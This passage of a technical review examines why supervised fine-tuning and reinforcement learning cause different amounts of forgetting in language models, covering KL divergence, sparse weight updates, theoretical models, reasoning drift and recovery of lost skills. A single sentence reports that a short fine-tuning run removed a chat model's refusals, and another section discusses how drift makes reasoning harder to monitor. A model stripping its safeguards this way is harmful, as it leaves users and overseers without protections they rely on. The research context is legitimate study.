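| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation between KL divergence and the drop is 0.52. Its square, 0.27, can be compared with 0.71, although 0.27 comes from a straight-line fit and 0.71 from a curve.

In every row, GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. But between Self-SFT and SFT, the method with the larger divergence has the smaller drop in four of the six rows. KL divergence therefore separates GRPO from the two kinds of SFT here, but it doesn't reliably predict which kind of SFT causes the larger drop.

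Divergence predicts forgetting less well across different tasks. Qwen lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown with a divergence of 70.6. The Countdown figures are probably so large because the divergence adds up over every token of an answer, and answers that work through the puzzle are long. Without Countdown, the correlation rises to 0.61. A developer could not apply a safe divergence limit from one task to another.

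*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) suggests that averaging over tokens does not solve the problem. It compares several ways of teaching new material to the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the KUP dataset, a larger per-token divergence correlated with more forgetting on IFEval and MATH, but on BioASQ it often correlated with less forgetting on IFEval. Each correlation rests on only six runs, however, so even a correlation of 0.8 could arise by chance.

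Damage to circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a particular computation, may also predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT on science questions disrupted more of these circuits in Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct than reinforcement learning did, and caused more forgetting. But the reinforcement learning model learned the task more slowly, so part of the difference could be because it had learned less.

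### Changes outside the trained domain

Divergence on the new task can't show whether training changed the model's answers to other prompts, so *OPDArena*, published in October 2026, measures divergence on both. It compares training methods on five base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, each trained for one pass over about 50,000 mathematics problems.

Besides SFT and RLVR, it covers on-policy distillation, in which a teacher's token probabilities guide training on answers that the student wrote. Two of the teachers were copies of the student's own starting model, one already trained with SFT and the other with RLVR. The table gives changes in percentage points for four of the models, first on five mathematics tests and then on seven other tests:

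| Starting model (pretrained base) | SFT | RLVR | Distillation, SFT-trained teacher | Distillation, RLVR-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −2.42 / −0.95 | +5.15 / +1.03 | −3.68 / −0.21 | +6.08 / +1.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +9.79 / −4.50 | +6.48 / +0.23 | +2.21 / −2.72 | +6.17 / −0.24 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +14.93 / −2.88 | +10.03 / +0.66 | +8.88 / −2.15 | +10.84 / +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +16.00 / −2.83 | +14.07 / +0.75 | +13.02 / −4.14 | +14.16 / +0.75 |

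In every case, RLVR raised the average score on the other tests and SFT lowered it. The comparison is not entirely even, because SFT used ten times RLVR's learning rate and improved mathematics more on three of the four models. Answer format may also have hurt the SFT models. Nearly all their training solutions began with "Okay" or "Alright", and one of the seven tests, NQ-Open, ends a reply at the first comma, so a reply that opened with "Okay," would be cut off there. None of the starting models was instruction-tuned, so the results provide little evidence about skills such as conversation.

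To measure how far each model had moved, *OPDArena* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same value in both directions and never exceeds 0.69. In the earlier example with two acceptable answers, it is 0.10 for a shift from 50/50 to 90/10 and 0.19 for a shift from 50/50 to 99/1. KL(starting ‖ trained) more than triples from the first shift to the second.

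The ratio $\rho$ divides the divergence on the other tasks by the divergence on mathematics. A low ratio means that training mostly changed the model's behaviour on mathematics. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with divergences multiplied by 100:

| Training | Change on the other tests (points) | Divergence, mathematics | Divergence, other tasks | Ratio $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −4.50 | 7.70 | 2.63 | 0.341 |
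| RLVR | +0.23 | 4.06 | 0.34 | 0.084 |
| Distillation, SFT-trained teacher | −2.72 | 7.08 | 1.94 | 0.274 |
| Distillation, RLVR-trained teacher | −0.24 | 4.22 | 0.47 | 0.111 |
| Distillation, Qwen 3 8B base as teacher | −2.70 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.648 |

SFT changed the model about twice as much as RLVR did on mathematics, but nearly eight times as much on the other tasks. The student in the last row barely changed on mathematics, so the forgetting law would predict almost no forgetting, yet it lost 2.70 points elsewhere. Its divergence on the other tasks was a better indicator of this loss. Across the models in *OPDArena*, forgetting is more consistently associated with this out-of-domain divergence than with divergence on mathematics.

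### What the teacher adds

The students in these distillation runs all trained on their own fresh answers, so the differences between them must come from the teachers. *OPDArena* tests which part of a teacher matters by training Qwen 3 4B with different versions of Qwen 3 8B as the teacher and keeping everything else the same. Two of the teachers were constructed to pass on only what the 8B model had learned in training. For example, if training had doubled the 8B model's probability for a token, such a teacher doubled the student's own starting probability for that token, before rescaling.

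| Teacher | Mathematics (points) | Other tests (points) | Ratio $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pretrained base model | +1.01 | +0.31 | 0.643 |
| 8B model after SFT | +1.87 | −1.92 | 0.218 |
| Only the change from SFT | +1.99 | −0.88 | 0.157 |
| 8B model after RLVR | +12.49 | −0.23 | 0.138 |
| Only the change from RLVR | +14.70 | −0.19 | 0.142 |

With the SFT teacher, passing on only the change from SFT roughly halved the loss, so some of the loss seems to have come from imitating the larger model's general habits. Doing the same with the RLVR teacher made almost no difference. In the first row, the base-model teacher produced by far the highest ratio but no forgetting, because the student hardly changed, so a developer would need to look at the size of the change as well as the ratio.

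### Does reinforcement learning change fewer weights?

Another possible reason reinforcement learning causes smaller losses of old skills is that it leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, as Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

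Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. Those weights were enough to reproduce the training, with the new model averaging 41.9 per cent on five reasoning tests, against 40.3 per cent for the original. They thought the updates were sparse mainly because the model was already familiar with the training data. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90 per cent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 per cent unchanged.

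Shenfeld and colleagues replied that the sparsity came from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When the team repeated its training in the more precise 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that an update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bfloat16 value after rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, typical for reinforcement learning, the usual optimiser moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction to show. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, one step could be enough.

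Miahi and Belilovsky tested this on instruction-tuned models from three families. During GRPO, about 99 per cent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. In another GRPO run, reported in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), more than 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit weights changed at each update, but fewer than 1 per cent of their bfloat16 copies did. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent produced much sparser updates than AdamW.

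Rounding does not fully explain the sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the unchanged weights again with a test suited to bfloat16 and still found 36 to 92 per cent unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. But in five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. Training therefore seems to favour certain weights, and rounding then hides the small changes to the rest.

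*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) links those favoured weights to low Fisher information, meaning that small changes to them have little effect on the model's outputs. If so, which weights change may matter more for forgetting than how many. The number of changed weights is a poor predictor of forgetting because it depends on the number format and the learning rate. The lower learning rates common in reinforcement learning could produce both sparser updates and less forgetting without one causing the other.

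### Why a correlation is not enough

The same objection applies to KL divergence. A higher learning rate increases both divergence and forgetting, so the two will correlate across runs even if divergence doesn't cause forgetting. Using several checkpoints from the same run makes this worse, because almost anything that grows during training will then correlate with forgetting.

A better test is to change the divergence deliberately and see whether forgetting changes too. The ideal-label run was such a test, with the limits already described. Another way is to remove the KL penalty from GRPO. When Chen and colleagues did this, the balance of gain and drop mostly stayed the same.

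*OPDArena* reports a result that makes divergence harder to use as a predictor of forgetting. The SFT-trained teachers often opened answers with "Okay" or "Alright", which the students almost never did. Removing the teacher's feedback on the first token of each answer lowered the students' divergence on mathematics by 15 to 51 per cent and raised their mathematics scores by an average of 3.4 points. Their divergence on the other tasks also fell, by 2 to 18 per cent, but no model's accuracy on those tasks changed by more than 0.53 points. Much of the divergence evidently came from a harmless habit. A model can change its wording a great deal without losing a skill, and no measure of distance between outputs can distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't.

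Out-of-domain divergence is the better predictor, but it is less convenient for a developer who wants an early warning, because *OPDArena* measures it on the same tasks that it uses to test for forgetting. An accuracy test on those tasks would measure the loss directly. Measuring divergence requires no answer key, however, and may detect a small shift before any answers turn wrong. But it can't reveal forgetting in skills that those tasks don't cover, and a general-purpose model has too many skills to list.

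A developer can track divergence on the new task throughout a run, because measuring it requires only the training prompts and a copy of the starting model. A sudden rise would be a good reason to pause and test some old skills, but those tests are still worth running if divergence stays low.

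## Mathematical accounts of why the methods differ

Several groups have tried to derive the difference in forgetting from the training objectives. They use models far simpler than a language model, such as a short list of answers or a pair of bell curves. The proofs are sound for those models, so the main question is how much of each proof applies to a real network.

### The nearest correct solution

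A question usually has many correct answers, so a model can reach perfect accuracy in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the one closest to the starting model:

$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of models that always answer correctly, $\Pi$ is the set of models that the network can represent, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model.

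Suppose the starting model answers a question wrongly half the time, gives correct answer A 40 per cent of the time and gives correct answer B the other 10 per cent. If training removes the wrong answers and changes nothing else, A and B keep their ratio of four to one:

| Model | Wrong | A | B | KL(trained ‖ starting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the theorem | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
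| SFT on A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| SFT on B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

All three trained models have perfect accuracy, but SFT on B moves the model more than three times as far as reinforcement learning does.

The proof treats reinforcement learning as a repeated cycle of two steps:

1. The model writes answers, and training keeps only the correct ones. Among all distributions with no wrong answers, the kept answers form the one closest to the current model, as measured by KL(kept ‖ current).
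2. Training fits the network to the kept answers by reducing KL(kept ‖ network).

A policy gradient update, the kind that REINFORCE and GRPO make, is a small move in the second step. Established results show that repeating the two steps leads to the nearest correct solution, as long as the network fits the kept answers almost exactly each time. SFT has no counterpart to the first step, so where it ends up depends on its examples.

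The size of reinforcement learning's advantage depends on the question. If the starting model gives a correct answer with total probability $p$, the nearest correct solution lies at a distance of $-\ln p$. SFT on a single answer with probability $q$ ends at a distance of $-\ln q$. When only one answer is correct, the two distances are equal, and the theorem gives reinforcement learning no advantage. This is rare in practice because an "answer" here includes all of the model's reasoning, which the model can word in many ways.

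### Gaps in the first argument

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs the network's possible distributions to form an exponential family, which is generally not true of neural networks. Their conditions also conflict if taken literally, because they require every model in the family to give every answer some probability, including the wrong ones, so no model in the family can always be correct. Treating the nearest solution as a limit approached during training would resolve the conflict.

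The need for an almost exact fit in every cycle is a bigger problem, because real training takes only a small step on each batch. Consider the simplest possible model, with one adjustable number $\theta$ per answer, very small steps and no KL penalty. If $J$ is the current accuracy, the number for answer A changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_A}{dt}=\pi_A\,(1-J)$$

A starts out four times as likely as B, so its number rises four times as fast, and the ratio of A to B grows. By the time accuracy reaches 99 per cent, A makes up about 97 per cent of the correct answers, up from 80. With endless training, B disappears. Cheng and colleagues note the same behaviour in their theoretical model, where training without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Even a tiny penalty would eventually restore the 80/20 split, but Shenfeld and colleagues used none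 in their language experiments.

So plain policy gradient doesn't reach the nearest solution in this example. The broader idea still holds, though, because a model that always gives answer A has moved by 0.92, far less than the 2.30 for SFT on B. Reinforcement learning favours answers that were already likely, which is enough to keep it away from the most distant solutions.

A larger gap remains even if the theorem holds exactly. It concerns the questions used in training, while forgetting happens on other questions. *TMS* (2026) includes a bound that does apply to old tasks:

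$$\big|\text{change in average score}\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old task}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big]$$

But this bound depends on the divergence on the old task's prompts, which the nearest-solution theorem does not limit. The bound is also loose. It allows the score to change by up to 20 percentage points if the divergence is 0.02 on every old prompt, and by any amount if the divergence is 0.5.

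Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old skills. They do have some evidence from their digit classifier, where they compared the direction of each training update with the direction that would most increase the error on clothing images, the old task. Updates that caused a larger KL change on the new task tended to align more closely with that harmful direction. The comparison ignores the size of each update, so bigger steps alone can't explain the pattern, but it is only a correlation in a very small network.

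### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues begin with an ideal distribution for the trained model. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, it has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the starting model as the reference:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the SFT examples also come from this ideal distribution, the two objectives become

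$$L_{\text{SFT}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\text{constant},\qquad J_{\text{RL}}=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)+\text{constant}$$

SFT therefore minimises KL(ideal ‖ trained), while reinforcement learning minimises KL(trained ‖ ideal). This would seem to make models forget more under reinforcement learning, because KL(trained ‖ ideal) can stay fairly small if the trained model covers one part of the ideal and drops another, whereas KL(ideal ‖ trained) is large if the model misses any part.

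To find out why the experiments show the opposite, Chen and colleagues simulated an ideal distribution with two bell-shaped peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They measured how much the trained model overlapped with each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT used samples from the new peak, while reinforcement learning used samples from the model being trained.

When the model had only one peak, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than SFT. By the time overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and by 0.64 under SFT. SFT stretched the model's single peak, which left slightly more of it over the old peak, whereas reinforcement learning moved it toward the new one.

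The result reversed when the model had two peaks and one of them already covered the old knowledge. For the same gain, SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact. All the SFT samples came from the new peak, so training took probability away from the old peak to cover them. Reinforcement learning also drew samples from the model's old peak, which already matched the ideal and needed little correction. It could reach the target by moving only the other peak.

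Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-peak simulation, since they have many distinct behaviours. That seems reasonable, but the simulation also gives each peak its own position and width, so training can move one without disturbing the other. In a neural network, the same weights produce old and new behaviour. It is also uncertain how well the analysis of KL directions applies to real training. The SFT examples in their main experiments came from a 70B model, not from the ideal distribution, and removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their runs, although the formula for the ideal distribution requires one. They describe their simplified model as a source of intuition and say that a theoretical explanation is still needed.

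### Bounds for the two-peak model

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) formalized the two-peak picture and proved theorems about it. Let $w$ be the share of the trained model's probability in the old peak, and $\alpha$ the share that the target gives it. They distinguish two ways a model can forget. The old peak can lose its share $w$, or it can keep its share but move from its original position.

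For SFT on new-task data alone, they proved that the loss is lowest when $w$ is zero, even if the model already has both peaks exactly right. When the peaks don't overlap, keeping the old peak adds $-\ln(1-w)$ to the loss, which is 0.69 when $w$ is one half and 0.11 when $w$ is one tenth.

However, the old peak's share shrinks more and more slowly. In the time units of their equations, it takes about 3.1 units to fall from 50 to 25 per cent, another 4.8 to reach 12.5 per cent, and another 8.8 to halve again. A short or gentle run therefore never gets near complete forgetting, which fits the finding by Joshi and colleagues that gentler SFT can preserve most old skills.

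SFT can also keep the old peak if its data include old behaviour. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples comes from the old peak, the best value of $w$ is $\lambda$.

For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan minimise KL(trained ‖ target), where the target contains both peaks. The minimum is at $w=\alpha$, so the old peak keeps the intended share. The pull on its position depends on how easily a sample from the old peak could pass for one from the new peak. Under the target distribution, the probability of such a mix-up is at most

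$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. If the target gives each peak half the probability, the limit is 0.30 at a distance of 2, 0.068 at 4 and 0.006 at 6. Old skills that closely resemble the new task should therefore be more at risk than unrelated ones. The logic-puzzle runs of Li and colleagues would fit this, since training on one type of puzzle lowered scores on another.

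These theorems compare a reinforcement learning target that contains the old behaviour with SFT data that don't. Reinforcement learning would also end with $w=0$ if its target contained only the new peak, and SFT keeps the old peak when its data include it. The results show that including old behaviour in the target helps preserve it, but they don't show that the direction of the KL divergence does.

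An RLVR target also probably contains little of the old behaviour. The target distribution multiplies the weight of every rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues used. Suppose an old way of answering earns no reward and starts with 99 per cent of the probability, while rewarded answers have the other 1 per cent. In the target distribution, its share falls to about one in five million. Old behaviour survives in the target if it also earns the reward. It may also survive on prompts outside the training set, but the two-peak model has no prompts, so it can't represent that case.

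Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also identify cases in which on-policy training fails to protect the old peak. One is TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single hard problem while it searches for a solution. If the KL penalty is too weak, the model can move from the old peak to one that earns more reward. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) does better in their analysis, but the student retains only as much of the old behaviour as its example-guided teacher does.

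Another risk is that a small batch will contain no old behaviour. If the old peak has only 1 per cent of the probability, this will happen in 53 per cent of batches of 64 samples from the model, and those updates will be based only on the new task. Replacing 5 per cent of the samples with stored examples of old behaviour lowers that share to 2 per cent. The algorithm can then reweight the samples so that the objective stays the same.

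### Choosing among strategies

In Cheng and colleagues' theory, reinforcement learning can cause forgetting. The theory treats answering a question as choosing a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carrying it out. Training on one question changes the choice of strategy on another, by an amount that depends on how similar the language model's internal features are for the two questions.

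For a question $x'$ outside the training set, each strategy $z$ gets a total score:

$$\text{support}(z)=\sum_{i\,:\,z\text{ works on }x_i} c(x',x_i)$$

The sum covers the training questions $x_i$ on which the strategy works, and $c(x',x_i)$ is the similarity of $x_i$ to the new question $x'$. Cheng and colleagues proved that, when the KL penalty is vanishingly small, reinforcement learning ends up using only the strategies with the highest support, in their original proportions to one another.

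SFT follows the same rule with one change: a strategy gets support only from the training questions whose example answer uses it. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three strategies. Reinforcement learning favours the first two equally, while every SFT example uses the second. If a task needs one particular strategy, and the model always succeeds when it picks that one, accuracy changes as follows:

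| Strategy the task needs | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Third | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning preserves more here because it rewards every strategy that works on the training questions, including ones that no example demonstrates. SFT does better on tasks that suit the teacher's strategy, and Cheng and colleagues cite their Qwen model's gain in science after SFT. Reinforcement learning leaves the ratio between the first two strategies unchanged but still removes the third completely. A model can therefore stay as close as possible to its starting point on the training questions and still lose a skill elsewhere.

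The theory also applies to repeated attempts. Given ten attempts at a task that needs the third strategy, the model in this example would succeed at least once 89 per cent of the time before training and never after it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which Qwen could rarely solve before training, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. The theory is consistent with both patterns, because training can suppress or strengthen a rare strategy. To predict which will happen, a researcher would need to know which strategies work on which questions and how similarly the model treats the questions.

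The theorem also describes an extreme end point. The first two strategies both survive only because their support is exactly equal. If all training questions were equally similar to the new one, and the first strategy worked on just one more of them than the second, the second would eventually disappear too. Real runs stop long before that, so a partial shift between strategies is more realistic than the complete loss of one.

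The proof also assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed during training and that no training question's features are a combination of the others'. With 48,000 questions, the second assumption would require at least 48,000 numbers to describe each question, many times more than a 14B model uses to represent a token.

The mathematical model also assumes a fixed list of strategies, whereas real training might create new ones. Cheng and colleagues examined 3,840 answers from the trained Qwen model, and 12.7 per cent used a method that didn't appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may not have been new, since a method that the starting model uses 1 per cent of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 85 per cent of the time.

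### Unlimited language drift

The text that reasoning models write before the final answer is sometimes hard to follow, with odd phrasing or words that have shifted in meaning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) call this language drift and measure it as KL(human ‖ model), the divergence from how people would write the reasoning and answer to how the model writes them.

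They proved that RLVR allows unlimited drift, while SFT does not. For RLVR, they considered a model that writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write and then gives the correct answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, because the reward depends only on the answer, but the drift grows without limit. SFT trains on the reasoning as well as the answer, so there is a limit to how far a model can be from the training examples if its SFT loss hasn't risen. Those examples are a fixed distance from human writing.

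The result covers what the objectives permit, which may differ greatly from what happens in training. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls, even if no real algorithm would produce that sequence. The limit for SFT is finite but could be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio between human and training-data probabilities over all possible texts. They accept that an SFT run may drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

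They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggested that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance. The theorem doesn't show this, because accuracy alone can cause drift. A perfectly accurate model gives wrong answers zero probability, and since people sometimes make mistakes, its drift, KL(human ‖ model), is infinite however clearly it writes. Near-perfect accuracy can require very little drift. If people get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time, a model that gets it wrong once in 10,000 tries needs a drift of only 0.60. On a question that people get right 1 per cent of the time, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time needs a drift of at least 4.5, but that could come from better reasoning in ordinary English.

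The experiments test whether drift occurs in practice. Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with SFT and with a variant of GRPO. They searched for good settings for both methods and trained each model five times per method. They then gave three other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict which answer it was leading to. In the table, a negative legibility score means the RLVR models' reasoning was harder to follow than the SFT models' reasoning.

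| Starting model (pretrained base) | Solved before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, best models | Legibility, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Accuracy before training counts an answer as correct even if the model went on to write further questions and answers, as base models tend to do. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning, unlike Qwen's, was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when RLVR has to find new behaviour, but not when it can strengthen behaviour the model already has.

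They also tested how well models from separate runs of the same method understood one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models did worse than the SFT models, which suggests that the RLVR runs had diverged from one another.

This fits the theory, but three models and one dataset are too few to establish it. Qwen differs from the other two models in architecture, pretraining data and initial skill. The reported scores compare RLVR with SFT, not with the starting model. Because SFT trained on clear worked solutions, the gap could come partly from SFT making the reasoning clearer. Weak models also write a lot of faulty mathematics, which is hard to follow for reasons unrelated to language. In one example, the trained Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could be a shift in meaning or an ordinary mistake.

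The drift proof is compatible with the nearest-solution theorem. As Sullivan and Koller point out, a reward for correct answers can allow solutions far from the original model while training still tends to find ones close to it. The proof shows that the protection against forgetting must come from how training searches for answers, because the reward places no limit on how the model reasons.

That protection is also weaker on unfamiliar tasks, because even the closest solution to a hard new task can be far from the starting model. The distance to the nearest correct solution is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the starting model answers correctly. The distance is 0.5 for a question that the model gets right 61 per cent of the time, 2.5 at 8 per cent, 3.5 at 3 per cent, and 13.8 for a question it gets right once in a million attempts. These larger distances may be one reason why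 *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* found catastrophic forgetting under reinforcement learning when the tasks were unfamiliar.

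## Tests of whether a lost ability can be recovered

Training erases an ability if the model's weights no longer hold what the task requires. It suppresses an ability if the weights still hold it but the model no longer uses it on the test prompts. An accuracy score can't distinguish the two, but a suppressed ability should be much easier to restore, so researchers test for suppression by trying to bring the ability back with a different prompt, a little training or an edit to the weights.

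Changing the prompt is the simplest test. In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan recovered lost skills by rewording prompts so that they looked less like the fine-tuning data. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite this result in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as a sign that a lower score need not mean lost knowledge. Similarly, Li and colleagues' puzzle-trained model could still solve most MATH500 problems with one template but hardly any with another. Rewording a question doesn't teach a model how to solve it, so if the score recovers, that is strong evidence that the model still had the ability. A score that stays low is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because some other wording might have worked.

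### Retraining on half of the old facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested for hidden knowledge by retraining. They built a language model from scratch so that they knew exactly what it had learned:

1. The model learned statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a birth city and an employer.
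2. SFT taught it to answer questions about the same people.
3. Further SFT taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

In the first 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. Zheng and colleagues then retrained saved copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got almost everything right, and the copy from the end of the third stage still scored 96 per cent.

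This design is convincing because nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the retraining could only teach the model how to answer. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero.

Zheng and colleagues call such a loss spurious forgetting. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question-answering stage had, which suggests that they were undoing that stage. Freezing the model's lowest layers during the third stage, without using any old data, raised final accuracy on the original people from 11 to 44 per cent. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised that accuracy to 77 per cent.

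### When relearning is misleading

Most skills are harder to separate from a model's other knowledge than invented birthdays are. Suppose a model trained on chemistry gets worse at Python, then improves from 20 to 60 per cent after a hundred Python exercises. It may have kept the skill, or it may have relearned it quickly from what it knows about logic and other programming languages. A comparison model that never knew Python would help distinguish these explanations. If that model improved from 20 to 55 per cent on the same exercises, a gain of 35 points, only the other 5 points of the first model's 40-point gain would be evidence of retained ability.

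Zheng and colleagues also removed a chat model's refusals with a very short fine-tuning run and restored nearly all of them with another. Refusing follows a simple pattern, though, so a few examples might teach it to a model that had never refused. Thede and colleagues saw partial recovery when DPO followed SFT, but the preference data covered some of the skills that recovered, so DPO may have retaught them.

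Recovery is easier to interpret when the later training has nothing to do with the lost skill. Zheng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in a row. The table follows three of them, in per cent:

| Point in the sequence | Tone of financial statements | Stance of Chinese posts | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training on that task | 71.3 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
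| After science questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| After a first arithmetic task | 62.4 | 41.8 | 24.5 |
| After a second arithmetic task | 66.6 | 43.3 | 22.4 |
| After simplifying news articles | 56.4 | 45.9 | 23.9 |

Training on arithmetic can't teach a model to judge the tone of a financial statement, so most of that ability must have survived. Both tasks whose scores fell to zero ask for a label, and even guessing would earn some points, so the model had probably stopped giving labels at all. Spurious forgetting explains the scores that rebounded, but the science score never recovered, and the training sequence doesn't show whether that ability was suppressed or lost.

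### A shift that hides old facts

Palit and colleagues studied why such losses can reverse without any old data. They taught a small transformer facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's answers came from separate lists, such as one list of hometowns for A and another for B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and later declined slowly.

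The collapse came from a change that all the old facts shared. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and favours the answer with the highest one. For an old fact $a$, Palit and colleagues split $\Delta z_a$, the amount by which training has changed its scores, into two parts:

$$\Delta z_a = s + r_a$$

The shared part $s$ is the average change for group A's facts of the same kind, such as all the hometowns, and $r_a$ is the part specific to this fact. Suppose the model gives a person's true hometown, Boston, a score of 8, another city on A's list 5, and a city on B's list 4. If training adds 6 to every city on B's list, the B city now scores highest, at 10. Boston still scores higher than the other A city, so the fact has not been lost. When Palit and colleagues subtracted $s$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

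The shift reverses because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large common component leaves less room for the features that distinguish one person from another. This does no harm while the model is still wrong about the new people. Once the model has learned about them, the shift interferes with those features, and training reduces it.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a base model, on facts it had learned in pretraining. Training it on invented people with randomly assigned attributes produced the same collapse and recovery. Training it on real products and their manufacturers produced a loss that never reversed. They explain that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift stays useful and further training does not undo it.

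An edit to the weights showed that most of the old facts were still stored in both cases. For each weight matrix, Palit and colleagues took the difference between the trained and starting weights and removed its largest component. Recall of the old facts largely returned, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit involved no training, so the model could not have relearned the old facts. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones.

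In the small transformer, higher learning rates worsened the collapse. Some of the heavy forgetting that Joshi and colleagues avoided with gentler SFT might therefore have been reversible. But Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, and in only one pretrained model, so skills such as following instructions may behave differently.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

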